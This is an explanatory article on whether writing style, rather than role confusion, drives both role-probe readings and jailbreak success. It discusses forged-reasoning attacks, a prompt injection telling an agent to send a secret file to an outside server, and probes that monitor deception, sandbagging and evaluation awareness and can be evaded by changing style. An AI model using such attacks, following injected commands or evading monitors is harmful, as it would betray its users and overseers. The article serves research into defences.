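# Writing style as a common cause of probe readings and jailbreak success in language models

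## Probes, jailbreaks and style: the terms and the causal question

A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict some property of a text from the numbers a language model computes while processing it. A jailbreak is an input written to make a model produce what its developer trained it to refuse. In experiments published in 2026, the output of one kind of probe rose with jailbreak success, and the experimenters concluded that the probe measures the mechanism by which the attacks work. Another possible explanation is that a certain writing style both raises the probe's output and makes the model comply. The two would then rise together even if the quantity the probe measures had no effect on compliance.

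### Activations and linear probes

A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each layer of the network computes a vector (a list of numbers, often several thousand long) for every token, called an activation. Many researchers suppose that an activation encodes information as a weighted sum of feature vectors. Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, write this sum as x = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + …, where x is the activation, each v represents one feature of the text, and each weight a is how strongly that feature is present. When the feature vectors are nearly at right angles to one another, the inner product of x with a given v approximately recovers that feature's weight, so a linear classifier can read the feature from the activation.

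The probes at issue here are multinomial logistic regressions. For each label r, training fits a weight vector wᵣ and a constant bᵣ. Given the activation h of one token, the probe assigns label r the probability

P(r | h) = exp(wᵣ·h + bᵣ) / Σₛ exp(wₛ·h + bₛ)

where the sum runs over all the labels. Comparing two labels makes the geometry plainer:

log [P(r | h) / P(s | h)] = (wᵣ − wₛ)·h + (bᵣ − bₛ)

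Only the component of h along wᵣ − wₛ affects the odds between r and s, so the probe distinguishes them along that direction. With two labels, a log-odds of 0 gives a probability of 0.5 and a log-odds of 2 gives about 0.88.

In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) trained probes of this kind to predict which source a token belongs to, using neutral web text that they placed under each source's label in turn. They define CoTness (after "chain of thought") as the probability that a token belongs to the model's own reasoning, and Userness as the probability that it belongs to the user. They score a whole passage by averaging over its tokens. A probe reading is a score of this kind. Researchers take it from the model, and it plays no part in computing the model's answer.

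### Roles, attacks and attack success

A language model receives a chat as one continuous string, although a person sees separate turns. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *A Theory of Prompt Injection (and why you should study roles)*, describe how the provider's software divides that string with role tags, special tokens that mark each stretch of text as coming from the system, the user, the model's reasoning, the assistant (the model's visible replies) or a tool. The tags are supposed to determine how the model uses the text. The model should carry out requests in user text, act on the conclusions in its reasoning, and treat tool output, such as a retrieved webpage, as information and not as instructions. System instructions take priority over the user's, and the user's take priority over anything in a tool's output.

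In a prompt injection, text from a low-ranking source gains the authority of a higher-ranking one. A user's message may imitate the system's instructions or the model's own earlier output. An agent, which is a model that acts through software tools, may fetch a webpage that contains a hidden command. Jailbreaks and prompt injections overlap, but many jailbreaks don't impersonate anyone. Ye and colleagues study attacks that use impersonation, especially forged reasoning, which is text written to resemble the model's own chain of thought. Their hypothesis, called role confusion, is that a model treats text as coming from the role it sounds like, regardless of its tag.

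Researchers usually measure an attack by its attack success rate (ASR), the share of attempts that a judge, normally another language model, counts as successful. In the chat experiments, Ye and colleagues gave the judge the original harmful request and the target model's final output. The judge classified the output as a harmful answer, a refusal or a redirection to something harmless, and only harmful answers counted as successes. In their first agent experiment, the injected command told the agent to send a secret file to an outside server. The judge read the transcript of the whole run and counted any attempt to send the file, even if the upload failed. The transcript includes the attack text, whose wording could in principle influence the judge as well as the agent. Other judge models returned identical verdicts on all 200 of these runs, so a quirk of one judge is unlikely to explain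 the results, but the judges could share a bias.

Judges are less dependable in other settings. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, re-scored a fixed set of outputs from models that had picked up harmful behaviour after narrow training. The measured rate of misalignment ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%, depending on the judge and how the scoring treated borderline values.

### Style and content

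Style here means a text's syntax, word choice and format, and content means what the text states or asks for. *Text Style Transfer* (2020), a survey of methods for rewriting text automatically, makes a similar distinction, with content as the subject matter or argument and style as the way the author describes things. The survey also reports that people who build rewriting systems use a looser definition, in which style is any label that separates two collections of text, such as formal and informal, or positive and negative. That definition counts sentiment as style, even though rewriting a favourable review as a hostile one changes what it claims. *Low-Level Linguistic Controls for Style Transfer and Content Preservation* (2019) proposes a stricter definition for literary style, based on counts of surface features such as personal pronouns, prepositions and punctuation.

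*From Theories on Styles to their Transfer in Text* (2021) acknowledges that the field lacks a stable definition of style. Style and content often do not vary independently, although the assumption that a text can take on any style without losing its meaning requires that they do. *Contextualizing Variation in Text Style Transfer Datasets* (2021) describes rewrites of expert prose for lay readers that keep the general meaning but lose details, and changes of sentiment that keep most details but alter the meaning. According to *Text Style Transfer* (2024), some methods even assume that each token carries either style or content, but never both.

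Forged reasoning violates that last assumption. Text in the manner of a model's private reasoning refers to the user in the third person and often uses "we" for whoever is doing the reasoning. A count of surface features would record these as style, but they also indicate who is speaking, which is part of the content. Ye and colleagues use "style" in two senses. When they reword forged reasoning to remove its characteristic style, which is called destyling, they mean lexical and syntactic markers. When they compare several models, they define style as the "semantic and syntactic content of the text" and sort texts by who produced them. A finding that style in this wider sense drives a probe reading does not show whether the wording or the meaning caused the reading.

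### Three diagrams, one correlation

Suppose a model has an internal variable that represents whose text it is processing. Changing the text's style shifts this variable and also changes how often the model complies with an attack. At least three causal diagrams fit these two facts.

In the mediation diagram, style changes behaviour by changing the internal variable, which is called a mediator because it lies on the path from cause to effect. Holding the variable fixed while changing the style would therefore leave compliance unchanged.

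In the common-cause diagram, one arrow runs from style to the internal variable and a separate arrow runs from style to behaviour. The second effect may arise because confident, procedural prose makes a compliant continuation more likely, regardless of how the model represents the author. Holding the internal variable fixed would then have no effect on whether the attack succeeds.

In the mixed diagram both routes operate, and the variable carries part of the effect.

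A small linear model shows why a correlation cannot choose between them. Let S measure style, V the internal variable, Y the model's tendency to comply and M the probe reading, and write

V = aS + e

Y = bV + cS + u

M = V + m

where e, u and m are independent sources of variation unrelated to S. The coefficient a is the effect of style on the variable, b the effect of the variable on behaviour, and c the effect of style on behaviour by any other route. The covariance between reading and compliance is then

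Cov(M, Y) = b[a²Var(S) + Var(e)] + ac·Var(S)

Under mediation, c is zero and only the first term remains. Under a common cause, b is zero and only the second remains. In the mixed case, both remain. If style raises the variable and each active route raises compliance, the covariance is positive in all three cases, so a plot of attack success against probe reading slopes upward in each. A steep slope does not distinguish the cases either, because a strong common cause also produces one.

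Experimenters can take the probe reading from the input before the model generates any tokens, so the model's compliance cannot have caused the reading. Comparing only texts of one style removes every term that contains Var(S) and leaves b·Var(e), so this comparison is more informative than the pooled correlation.

### The dispute

Ye and colleagues argue for mediation. In their account, the model internally represents text that sounds like a role as that role, the text gains the role's authority, and the safety failure follows. Owain Mogford, a professional red-teamer (someone who attacks systems to find their weaknesses), replicated the work on a home computer and proposed the common-cause explanation on the forum LessWrong. He accepts that the attack is a real problem and that the probe detects something in the activations beyond surface keywords. He asks whether what the probe measures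 causes the model's behaviour or only correlates with the real cause. He compares the probe to a thermometer, which can show who is ill, though cooling it cures nobody. *steering role confusion*, a follow-up by participants in the July 2026 cohort of the CAMBRIA training programme, starts from the same concern that stylistic cues and false declarations of role might affect the model's role representation and its compliance independently.

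### The reading, the direction and the variable

Mogford adds that role confusion "might be the fever, not the disease". A thermometer reading is distinct from the fever it measures, and a doctor could show that the reading has no effect on the illness without learning anything about the fever. Probe readings must likewise be distinguished from what they measure, and probes involve one more item that must be kept separate.

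A probe's reading is the score it gives, and its direction is the line in activation space along which it computes that score. The internal variable is whatever state of the network represents "this came from the user" when the model computes its next token. Training a probe selects a direction that separates the training labels, but it does not require the network to use that direction. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) treats it as a long-standing point that an accurate probe need not measure the property it is named for. For example, Gupta and colleagues ran two existing deception probes on honest text that shared surface features with deceptive text, such as sarcasm and recited lines, and the probes often flagged it as deceptive.

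Even a probe that picks up the right information can pick it up in the wrong place. Wattenberg and Viégas show how with a hypothetical network. Suppose the earlier layers mark toxic content along a vector v, and the next layer adds to each token's activation a transformed copy of the activation before it:

t′ᵢ = tᵢ + A·tᵢ₋₁

Here A is a fixed matrix that changes the direction of vectors. After this layer, toxicity in the current token lies along v and toxicity in the previous token lies along Av. If the last token of each prompt is a harmless function word, a probe trained only on that token will find the direction Av, and it may predict toxic output very well. The model's next word could still depend much more on v. Subtracting Av from the activations would then achieve little, and an effective intervention would need a different mixture of the two vectors. Wattenberg and Viégas call this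 gap a predict/control discrepancy. Their network shows only that the gap is plausible, but they cite several studies of real models in which the best vector for predicting a behaviour differed from the best vector for changing it.

So evidence that the probe's direction does not cause a behaviour need not be evidence that the variable doesn't. The usual test is steering, in which experimenters add a chosen vector to a model's activations during a run and check whether its behaviour changes. If steering along the probe's direction has no effect, the variable may play no causal part, or it may matter and the probe may have found only a correlate of it. Mogford grants in his caveats that steering along the probe's own axis could at most show that this axis does not control the behaviour. Charles Ye, replying to him as charlescye, goes further. He describes the probe directions as downstream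 measurements of an internal role feature and says that the paper's causal claim is about role confusion itself.

That defence is legitimate, but a variable that nobody can locate in the activations is hard to test. Its defenders have to support it with experiments on the text or along some other direction. Gupta and colleagues are about right that failed steering weakens claims about mechanism but leaves a feature just as useful for detection. Similarly, if steering along a different vector raises compliance, that is evidence for some role-like variable, but it does not show that the original probe's direction is a cause.

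### Monitoring and repair

The causal question hardly matters for some purposes. Ye and colleagues suggest that a mismatch between a text's tag and its probe reading could flag an injection before the model responds. Such a monitor only needs to predict, and the probe reading can do that equally well whether what it measures mediates the attack's success or only shares a cause with it. Gupta and colleagues accept behavioural evidence as enough to motivate monitoring, but require interventions and tests of rival explanations for claims about why a behaviour occurs.

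The prediction must hold when the style changes, because the attacker chooses the style. If style also affects behaviour independently of what the probe measures, an attacker may find wording that exploits this effect without raising the reading. Work on deception probes suggests that broader training helps somewhat. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) found that training probes on varied styles raised their AUROC on unseen styles by about 0.06. AUROC is the probability that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. A single probe may still cover too little. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) gained 0.032 AUROC with one universal deception probe, compared with 0.108 when they matched probes to types of deception after the fact.

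A repair requires more of the theory to be true. *steering role confusion* suggests pushing activations back down where text inside a tool's output shows abnormally high Userness. In the linear model above, the total effect of style on compliance is ab + c, and a repair that stopped style from moving the internal variable would remove ab. That is the whole effect under mediation, a possibly small part of it in the mixed case, and none of it under a common cause. Under a common cause, the repair could also do harm. Pushing activations down along the probe's direction lowers the reading by construction, so a monitor that used the same probe would pass the text as safe even though the attack still worked.

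## Tests of what the probes respond to

In each of the three causal diagrams, style changes the model's internal variable, which changes the probe reading. This first step is easier to test than the rest, because experimenters can score any text with a probe without attacking the model. Ye and colleagues tested it on ordinary conversations. Other groups have changed the wording or format of text given to probes for harmful requests, deception and awareness of evaluation. Style changes most of these readings, but it can do so in different ways, only some of which support the claim that the probe measures how the attacks work.

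### How the role probes are trained

In ordinary chat data, style and role tags coincide. User turns carry user tags and often contain questions, while reasoning carries reasoning tags and reads like analysis. A probe trained on such data could learn to detect either the style or the tags. Ye and colleagues therefore used neutral web text and placed each passage once under every role's tags, so its wording cannot help the probe predict the role. For each model, they took 250 passages of 1,024 tokens from C4 and Dolma3, two collections of text used to train language models. This gave about 1,250 tagged sequences and 1.28 million tokens.

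The experimenters controlled separately for position. Many reasoning models place their reasoning inside the assistant's turn, so the visible reply always follows a block of reasoning, and a probe could identify assistant text by its distance from the reasoning tag. To prevent this, the experimenters filled the reasoning block with random text of varying length and discarded the filler's activations. The filler pushed the assistant passages later in the sequence, so they also put matching filler before the tags of the other roles.

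They then fitted one probe per layer on the activations of the passage, excluding those of the tags. Each probe thus learns how a tag changes the activations of the text after it. Most of the reported results come from middle layers.

Each probe had to pass two checks before it was used. It had to classify held-out web text accurately and identify the roles in real, correctly tagged conversations, even though it had never seen a conversation in training. The second check rules out probes that work only on the artificial data, but it cannot show whether a probe responds to tags or to style. The two agree in a correctly tagged conversation, so a probe that responded to either would pass.

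### The same text under different tags

To separate them, Ye and colleagues took a two-turn conversation about growing tomatoes and changed only its tags. They used gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI. With correct tags, the model's reasoning averaged 85% CoTness, compared with 3% for the user's text and 5% for the assistant's. Without tags, the reasoning still averaged 83% (82% in the paper's appendix). With the whole conversation wrapped in user tags, it averaged 85% CoTness and only 2% Userness. The Assistantness of the assistant's replies also changed little, from 96% with correct tags to 92% in both other conditions.

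The words are identical in all three conditions, so the tags contribute little to these readings and the text contributes most. Wording may not be the only cause, because even without tags the transcript keeps the order of question, analysis and reply, and the reasoning still mentions the user in the third person. Rewriting gives more direct evidence about wording, and destyling forged reasoning sharply lowers its CoTness.

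The probes also respond to cues other than wording. The reading for the system role falls steadily at later token positions, and inserting system tags does not change this. Forged reasoning starts with low CoTness, which rises over many tokens, so CoTness seems to depend more on accumulated context than on single keywords.

One conversation is weak evidence for a general claim, so the same group repeated the test on four models with 200 conversations sampled from two public datasets. They kept the human messages and had each model write its own replies. They then compared the user's text under correct tags with the same text after wrapping the entire conversation in tool tags.

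| Model | Userness under user tags | Userness under tool tags | Toolness under tool tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7% | 87.6% | 9.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 85.2% | 10.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1% | 78.7% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6% | 75.7% | 19.5% |

Under tool tags, the user's text keeps 76% to 88% Userness, which would fall to nearly zero if the reading followed the tags. The assistant's text keeps 85% to 98% Assistantness under the same tags, and the pattern holds from the early layers onward.

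Userness falls in all four models in the first conversation, so Ye and colleagues overstate the result when they write that "the tag is ignored". Near 100%, a small change in probability can be a large change in log-odds. If each average were a single token's probability, the drop from 99.7% to 87.6% in gpt-oss-20b would be a fall in log-odds from about 5.8 to 2.0, while the fall in gpt-oss-120b would be less than 0.3. The paper's appendix more accurately describes tags as weak offsets to a dominant effect of style, although the offset in gpt-oss-20b is not especially weak.

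### One feature or two overlapping ones

Text that sounds like reasoning gets probe scores similar to those of text with a reasoning tag. Ye and colleagues conclude that the model does not represent the style and the tag separately, and that both activate a single feature meaning "this is my reasoning". They qualify this in a footnote, where they describe the features as the "same up to overlapping linear projections". That qualification allows a second explanation, in which the model encodes the tag and the style separately and the probe's direction happens to pick up both.

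A small calculation shows how this could happen despite the careful training. Suppose an activation contains a tag feature along the vector t and a separate style feature along the vector s:

h = τt + σs + other features

Here τ and σ are the strengths of the two features. Leaving out the other features, a probe with direction w computes

w·h = τ(w·t) + σ(w·s)

The training text is identical under every tag, so σ cannot help the probe predict the label. But training also does little to push w·s toward zero. It would do that only if σ varied enough between passages to act as noise, and web text probably contains little that resembles a model's private reasoning. When the experimenters apply the probe to forged reasoning, σ is large, so any overlap between w and s raises the reading even though τ has not changed.

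Some overlap would not be surprising, because text with reasoning tags in a model's own training nearly always sounds like reasoning. The features for the tags and the style could therefore point in similar directions and still be distinct.

If there is only one feature, imitating the style produces the same internal change as adding the tag, and any later computation that relies on the tag will go wrong, which would support mediation. If there are two features, later layers could read the tag along a direction that avoids s and respond to the style by another route, as in the common-cause diagram. The experiments with changed tags would give high readings in either case.

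A model that handles roles properly also benefits from having two separate features. When a tool returns a chat transcript, the model should represent both that a tool supplied the text and that a user wrote some of its lines. High Userness under tool tags could reflect who wrote those lines, even if the model correctly represents that a tool supplied them.

*Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (Yoo and Skapars, 2026) summarises a 2019 argument by Hewitt and Liang, which gives two reasons why an accurate probe can mislead. The probe itself may have learned the task, or it may exploit surface features that correlate with the label. Hewitt and Liang's control tasks address the first possibility by training the same kind of probe on arbitrary labels. If it learns these almost as well as the real ones, its accuracy reflects the probe more than the model.

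Ye and colleagues acknowledge this worry but answer it with converging evidence instead of a control task. Real tags, imitated style and plain statements about who is speaking all raise the same readings, and the readings predict attack success. This makes it unlikely that the probes only memorised quirks of the web passages. But these inputs would also raise the same readings if they activated separate features that each overlap with the probe's direction, and the cause of the correlation between the readings and attack success is in dispute.

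A stricter test would train a probe to predict the tag on conversational text in which every style appears under every tag. If the probe could recover the tag regardless of style, the model would have to represent some information about the tag separately from style, which would contradict the strict one-feature reading. This result would not show that the information affects whether the model complies.

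### Crossing format with context

*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) applies a similar crossed design to evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use. Experimenters usually train probes for this ability to separate benchmark questions from chat messages, so the context (test or real use) coincides with the format. Devbunova added the two missing combinations. For real use in a benchmark format, Devbunova had a language model rewrite messages from ShareGPT, a collection of user conversations, as multiple-choice questions and structured word problems. For a test in a casual format, the study used opening lines from MuTual, a dialogue-comprehension dataset.

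The probe, trained in the usual way on activations from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, labelled 98.8% of the benchmark questions as evaluation. It gave the same label to 94.5% of the reformatted user messages and to none of the casual test lines, so it was clearly responding to format. Tone, another component of style, mattered little, since rewriting user messages in a formal academic tone without the benchmark template had almost no effect on the labels.

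Devbunova then trained a probe on all four combinations. On held-out examples, it mislabelled only 7.2% of the reformatted user messages and recognised every casual test line. This shows that a linear probe can learn to disregard format. However, the probe may have learned to recognise the text's source rather than evaluation, because all the deployment text came from ShareGPT and none of the evaluation text did. The perfect score on the MuTual lines makes this more plausible, since the first line of an everyday dialogue contains little to indicate a test. A crossed version of the role probes would avoid this problem, because experimenters can put any text under any tag.

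Another option is to match the training examples. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trains its probe on 16 pairs of prompts that frame one task either as a test or as a real request, and reports that each pair matches in style, length and topic. The prompts in each pair still differ in words that refer explicitly to testing or to use. The training examples for the role probes are matched more closely, with identical text, but even that does not control what will raise the score on new text.

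Models' own answers can also depend on format. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) gave 32 models Devbunova's prompts and asked them to identify evaluations. The best model reached an AUROC of only 0.622, and two that had done better on ordinary transcripts fell to roughly chance.

In a separate experiment, Nayan and colleagues reworded questions that test whether a model can tell if its developer is overseeing it. One Gemma 2 model's accuracy fell from 57.5% to 33.8%, while a probe trained on the original wording kept an AUROC of at least 0.98 on every rewritten version. The rewording changed the model's answers but barely changed the probe's ranking, as would be expected if style affected behaviour directly. The parallel with jailbreaks is loose, because answering a question about oversight differs from complying with a harmful request.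 AUROC also would not change if the rewording shifted every probe score by the same amount.

### Harmful requests and their phrasing

Probes for malicious input are a clearer case of style changing a reading. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained classifiers on the activations of several models to separate harmful requests from harmless ones. Accuracy exceeded 98% on held-out requests from the same datasets, but often collapsed on harmful requests from other datasets. In one case it fell to zero, meaning the classifier labelled every harmful request as harmless. Simple classifiers that only counted words and short phrases usually scored above 95% on the original datasets, so a classifier could be highly accurate there without detecting harmfulness itself.

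Wang and colleagues next had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each request with something innocuous while keeping its grammar and length. The probes correctly labelled only 8% to 37% of these requests as harmless. When GPT-4o paraphrased the innocuous requests from two of the datasets, accuracy rose to between 83% and 100%. The requests were harmless before and after the paraphrase, so the change in phrasing reversed most of the labels. The probes also responded to vocabulary, flagging 40% to 80% of a set of harmless questions that contain words associated with violence or crime.

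The probes in *False Sense of Security* were trained on harmful and harmless requests from different datasets, which also differed in phrasing. The role probes were not trained with this flaw, so the paper is not direct evidence against them, but it does show how much a probe's reading can depend on phrasing.

Phrasing may not explain every failure to transfer. *Prompted to Discriminate* (David and Fomin, 2026) cites earlier work by Fomin in which classifiers lost 8 to 16 AUC points on datasets withheld from training. Fomin found that the features that identify particular datasets did not account for this loss.

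David and Fomin trained probes with one of 13 datasets withheld at a time. They added a short instruction after the user's message that asked the model to classify it, and read the probe at the end of that instruction. This raised the AUC on withheld datasets by up to about 4 points. Asking the model to choose between the meaningless labels A and B worked about as well as asking for "malicious" or "benign". The instruction changes the activations the probe reads, so part of the probes' original weakness on withheld datasets came from when and where researchers took the reading. David and Fomin do not claim that the improved probe measures harmfulness itself.

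### Deception probes under changed style

In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (May 2026), Sachin Kumar trained probes on four sizes of Google's Gemma 3 model. Each model answered 1,000 factual questions, with one system prompt that requested honesty and another that requested false answers. The probes separated the two conditions with an AUROC of at least 0.998. Kumar then asked the models to answer in eight styles, including pirate speech, formal academic prose and slang. The average AUROC fell to 0.65 for the smallest model, 0.76 for the second smallest and 0.61 for the third. It fell to 0.49, no better than guessing, for the largest model, which has 27 billion parameters.

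According to Kumar, the original prompts specified no style, so the probes picked up incidental differences in how the models wrote under each prompt. Larger models follow style instructions more closely, which removes more of those differences. To test whether broader training would help, Kumar added training examples in four of the styles and evaluated the new probes on the other four, where they averaged 0.979 on the second-smallest model and 0.983 on the largest.

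The figures don't support Kumar's conclusion that the failure at larger scale was entirely an artefact of narrow training. The first experiment read the largest model at layer 27 and the second at layer 34, a change Kumar acknowledges. On the four unseen styles, the probe without extra training averaged 0.485 at layer 27 and 0.921 at layer 34. Moving to another layer therefore accounts for most of the apparent recovery, and the varied training adds about 0.06. The choice of layer is less of a concern for the role probes, whose readings follow style throughout the network.

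Even after controlling for style, Kumar found that between 29% and 41% of the supposedly deceptive answers may not have been deceptive, because the model answered correctly although the prompt told it to lie. In the two models Kumar checked, the probes scored these answers as highly as the successful lies, with an AUROC of at least 0.998 for both. The probes detect that the model was prompted to deceive, but do not distinguish answers that deceive from answers that don't.

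That condition might include an internal intention to deceive, which would be worth monitoring, but it also includes everything else the prompt changes. Training on varied styles cannot separate the intention from these other changes, because the system prompt still determines the label in every style.

### Restricting the probe to fewer directions

Researchers have also tried to remove superficial features by limiting which directions a probe can use. Yoo and Skapars trained deception probes on role-play scenarios and tested them on other datasets. They computed the top 100 principal components of the training activations, the directions along which those activations vary most, and searched for a subset that transferred well. When they used labelled examples from the new dataset to guide the search, a probe restricted to 8 to 15 components performed almost as well as one trained on that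 dataset. The activations contained the information needed for transfer, but the ordinary probe relied mostly on other directions.

A monitor usually won't have labelled examples of the deception it has to detect, so Yoo and Skapars had a language model describe each component from the texts that scored highest and lowest on it, and rate how well the contrast between those texts should generalise. They kept the 19 highest-rated components. For reports that conceal insider trading, AUROC rose from 0.706 to 0.881, closing 78% of the gap to the guided search. For sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, it rose only from 0.606 to 0.662, closing 25% of the gap. These results all come from one model, and Yoo and Skapars did not remove the selected components during a run to test whether they carry the contrasts described.

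Mahadik and Skapars (2026), in *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, derive the directions from personas. They asked a model to answer questions as deceptive personas, such as a spin doctor, and as honest ones, such as an archivist, and averaged its activations over each persona's replies. They then trained probes on only the three leading components of these averages. They used a similar procedure for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter or agree with the user. Across ten datasets, the restricted probes transferred better between most pairs of datasets. They did worse on some pairs, including cases where the training and test examples came from the same dataset. The main results come from a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, and results from an 8-billion-parameter model were broadly similar.

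Both methods help a probe generalize across datasets, but the datasets differ in topic and situation as well as style, so the probe may improve without depending less on style. Persona coordinates could even preserve that dependence, because a spin doctor and an archivist write differently, and an average over the tokens of their replies will reflect how they write as well as whether they deceive.

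## Experiments that rewrite the text in another style

A role probe's reading changes with the style of the text, but that alone does not explain why attacks succeed. Ye and colleagues therefore reworded attack text and recorded both the probe's reading and whether the attack succeeded. Other researchers have reworded harmful requests without using role probes. Their results bear on whether style can make a model more likely to comply when the text doesn't impersonate anyone.

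### Destyling forged reasoning

The requests came from StrongREJECT, a benchmark of 313 harmful prompts. For each request, Ye and colleagues had another language model write forged reasoning that imitated the target model's chain of thought and cited an invented policy permitting the request. They sent the request and the forged reasoning together as one user message and never revised a message that failed. All six target models were from OpenAI. On their own, the requests succeeded at most 4% of the time. With forged reasoning, they succeeded more than 80% of the time on both gpt-oss models and o4-mini, and 17% to 52% of the time on the three GPT-5 models.

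The forgery adds both an argument for complying and a reasoning style. To separate their effects, the experimenters had a language model remove the style from each forgery while keeping its argument. The mean attack success rate (ASR) fell from 61% to 10%. The plainly worded argument therefore raised success by at most about ten percentage points, and the reasoning style added another 51.

Ye and colleagues ran the probes on gpt-oss-20b. After the rewrite, the forgeries' average CoTness fell from 79% to 29%, while their Userness rose from 3% to 63%. The original forgeries had scored higher on CoTness than the model's real reasoning, which averaged 68%. Ye and colleagues suggest that a caricature of reasoning convinces the model more than its own thoughts do. A probe that mainly measured the strength of a style would also score a caricature above the original.

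The headline fall in ASR is an average across six models, while the fall in CoTness was measured in only one. The software developer Willison (2026) quotes a summary in which the experimenters describe the drop from 61% to 10% as a change in "average attack success in our dataset", and 61% is close to the 60% they report across all six models. The CoTness figures come from gpt-oss-20b alone, because the experimenters had access to o4-mini and the GPT-5 models only through an interface that does not expose activations. A separate analysis of 626 attempts does pair each reading with the outcome of the same attempt.

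Ye and colleagues caption the result "Style is causal". It is fair to conclude that style affects the outcome, provided that the rewrite changed only the style. However, Charles Ye concedes in the LessWrong thread *role confusion sounding like the cause is indistinguishable* that destyling changes many things at once.

### Partial rewrites

In the paper's appendix, Ye and colleagues tested parts of destyling separately. Besides the original and fully destyled forgeries, they tested versions with changes to only one phrase, five phrases, the pronouns or the syntax.

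| Change to the forged reasoning | CoTness | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79% | 61% |
| One phrase | 65% | 42% |
| Five phrases | 60% | 42% |
| Pronouns | 75% | 58% |
| Syntax | 42% | 26% |
| Full destyling | 20% | 10% |

Changing the pronouns had surprisingly little effect, lowering CoTness by only four points and ASR by three, whereas changing the syntax lowered them by 37 and 35. If the effect of full destyling came from what pronouns indicate about who is speaking, changing the pronouns alone should have produced much of the same drop.

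The six conditions fall almost on a straight line. A least-squares fit gives

ASR ≈ 0.86 × CoTness − 9

with both quantities in percentage points and a correlation of about 0.99. The endpoints do not produce this pattern by themselves, since the four partial rewrites alone give a slope of about 0.92 and a correlation of about 0.97.

It is tempting to read such a tight line as a dose-response curve, in which each point of CoTness buys 0.86 points of success. The linear model introduced earlier, in which style affects compliance through the internal variable (a, then b) and by any other route (c), shows why the line cannot establish that. Each row of the table averages over many attempts, so the random terms mostly cancel. Measured from a fully destyled baseline, a rewrite that leaves an amount S of the style gives

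average reading = aS

average compliance = (ab + c)S

Dividing the second by the first gives a slope of b + c/a. The points lie on a straight line under both mediation, where the slope is b, and a common cause, where it is c/a.

The numbers in the table illustrate this. Let S be 1 for the original forgery and 0 for full destyling, a difference of 59 points in CoTness and 51 points in ASR. Changing the syntax leaves CoTness 22 points above the destyled value, so S is about 0.37. Mediation predicts the ASR from the remaining CoTness (22 × 51/59), and a common cause predicts it from the remaining style (0.37 × 51). Both calculations add about 19 points to the destyled ASR, giving 29%. The observed ASR is 26%, which doesn't favor either explanation.

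This calculation treats style as a single quantity. If pronouns, phrases and syntax affected the probe reading and the outcome in different proportions, the points would scatter even if style were a common cause, so the ratios for separate rewrites provide some more information. The correlation of 0.99 is also little guide to individual attempts, because averaging over hundreds of requests removes most of the variation between them. Two variables that are weakly related in single attempts can have averages that correlate almost perfectly.

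Two of the table's figures need checking. The table lists 20% CoTness for full destyling, but the main results list 29%. Using 29% raises the slope to about 0.99 and leaves the correlation at about 0.99, so the pattern holds with either figure.

The other discrepancy is in the ASR column, which the table's heading attributes to gpt-oss-20b. The column's baseline is 61%, but elsewhere Ye and colleagues report that forged reasoning succeeds against that model more than 80% of the time. Both 61% and 10% match the averages for all six models. If the column holds those averages, the line relates readings from one model to behaviour mostly from other models. Activity inside gpt-oss-20b cannot influence what GPT-5 does, so such a correlation could arise only because the same texts affect both models, which may or may not happen through a similar internal variable in each.

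### Absurd justifications

Ye and colleagues offer a separate argument that the model mistakes forged reasoning for its own. A model should check an outside claim before acting on it but rely on a conclusion it has already reached. If it mistakes a forged conclusion for its own, the quality of the supporting argument should hardly affect whether it acts on that conclusion.

To test this, they asked the model that writes the forgeries to justify compliance by citing conditions irrelevant to safety, such as the user's clothing or the time of day. These absurd forgeries succeeded 60% of the time, compared with 63% for plausible ones. The difference is much smaller than the effect of destyling, and it is evidence against any explanation in which forgeries succeed because of the merits of their arguments.

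This result is weaker evidence of role confusion. If style is a common cause, it might itself make a model comply without examining the reasons given, which would produce the same result. A model might also rarely check claims about policy, whatever their style. The "plausible" forgeries cited invented policies too, so the test compares a false reason that sounds respectable with one that sounds silly.

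The experiments test plausible arguments both in the style of reasoning (61% success) and destyled (10%), but absurd ones only in the style of reasoning. It would help to test destyled absurd arguments too. If they succeeded much less often than 10% of the time, plausibility would affect success in plain text but not in reasoning-like text, as Ye and colleagues predict. If they also succeeded about 10% of the time, the lack of effect would not be specific to reasoning-like text. A difference is hard to detect when success rates are near zero, so the comparison would work best on models where destyled forgeries still succeed fairly often.

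### Direct and indirect effects

A rewriting experiment compares two versions of the same text, so it can measure the total effect of the rewrite on both the probe reading and the outcome. It does not show whether the rewrite changes the outcome by changing whatever the probe measures. Ye and colleagues make a stronger claim in their appendix, where they write that the CoTness results confirm "style-induced role confusion" as the causal mechanism.

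Researchers who study mediation state the missing step in terms of outcomes under hypothetical conditions. Let s be 1 for the original style and 0 for the destyled version. Write V(s) for the value the internal variable takes when the text has style s, and Y(s, v) for the outcome when the text has style s and the variable has value v. Averaged over requests,

total effect = Y(1, V(1)) − Y(0, V(0))

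indirect effect = Y(1, V(1)) − Y(1, V(0))

direct effect = Y(1, V(0)) − Y(0, V(0))

The indirect effect is how much the outcome changes when the style stays the same and only the variable changes, by as much as destyling would have changed it. The direct effect is the change in the outcome from changing only the style, with the variable held at its destyled value. The two add up to the total effect. In the linear model, the indirect effect equals ab and the direct effect equals c.

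Destyling lets experimenters measure Y(1, V(1)), the success of the original forgeries, and Y(0, V(0)), the success of the destyled ones. Rewriting can't produce the condition for Y(1, V(0)), in which the text still sounds like reasoning but the model represents its author as it would for the destyled version. Experimenters can try to create that condition by changing the activations, or estimate Y(1, V(0)) statistically from differences in probe readings among texts of the same style.

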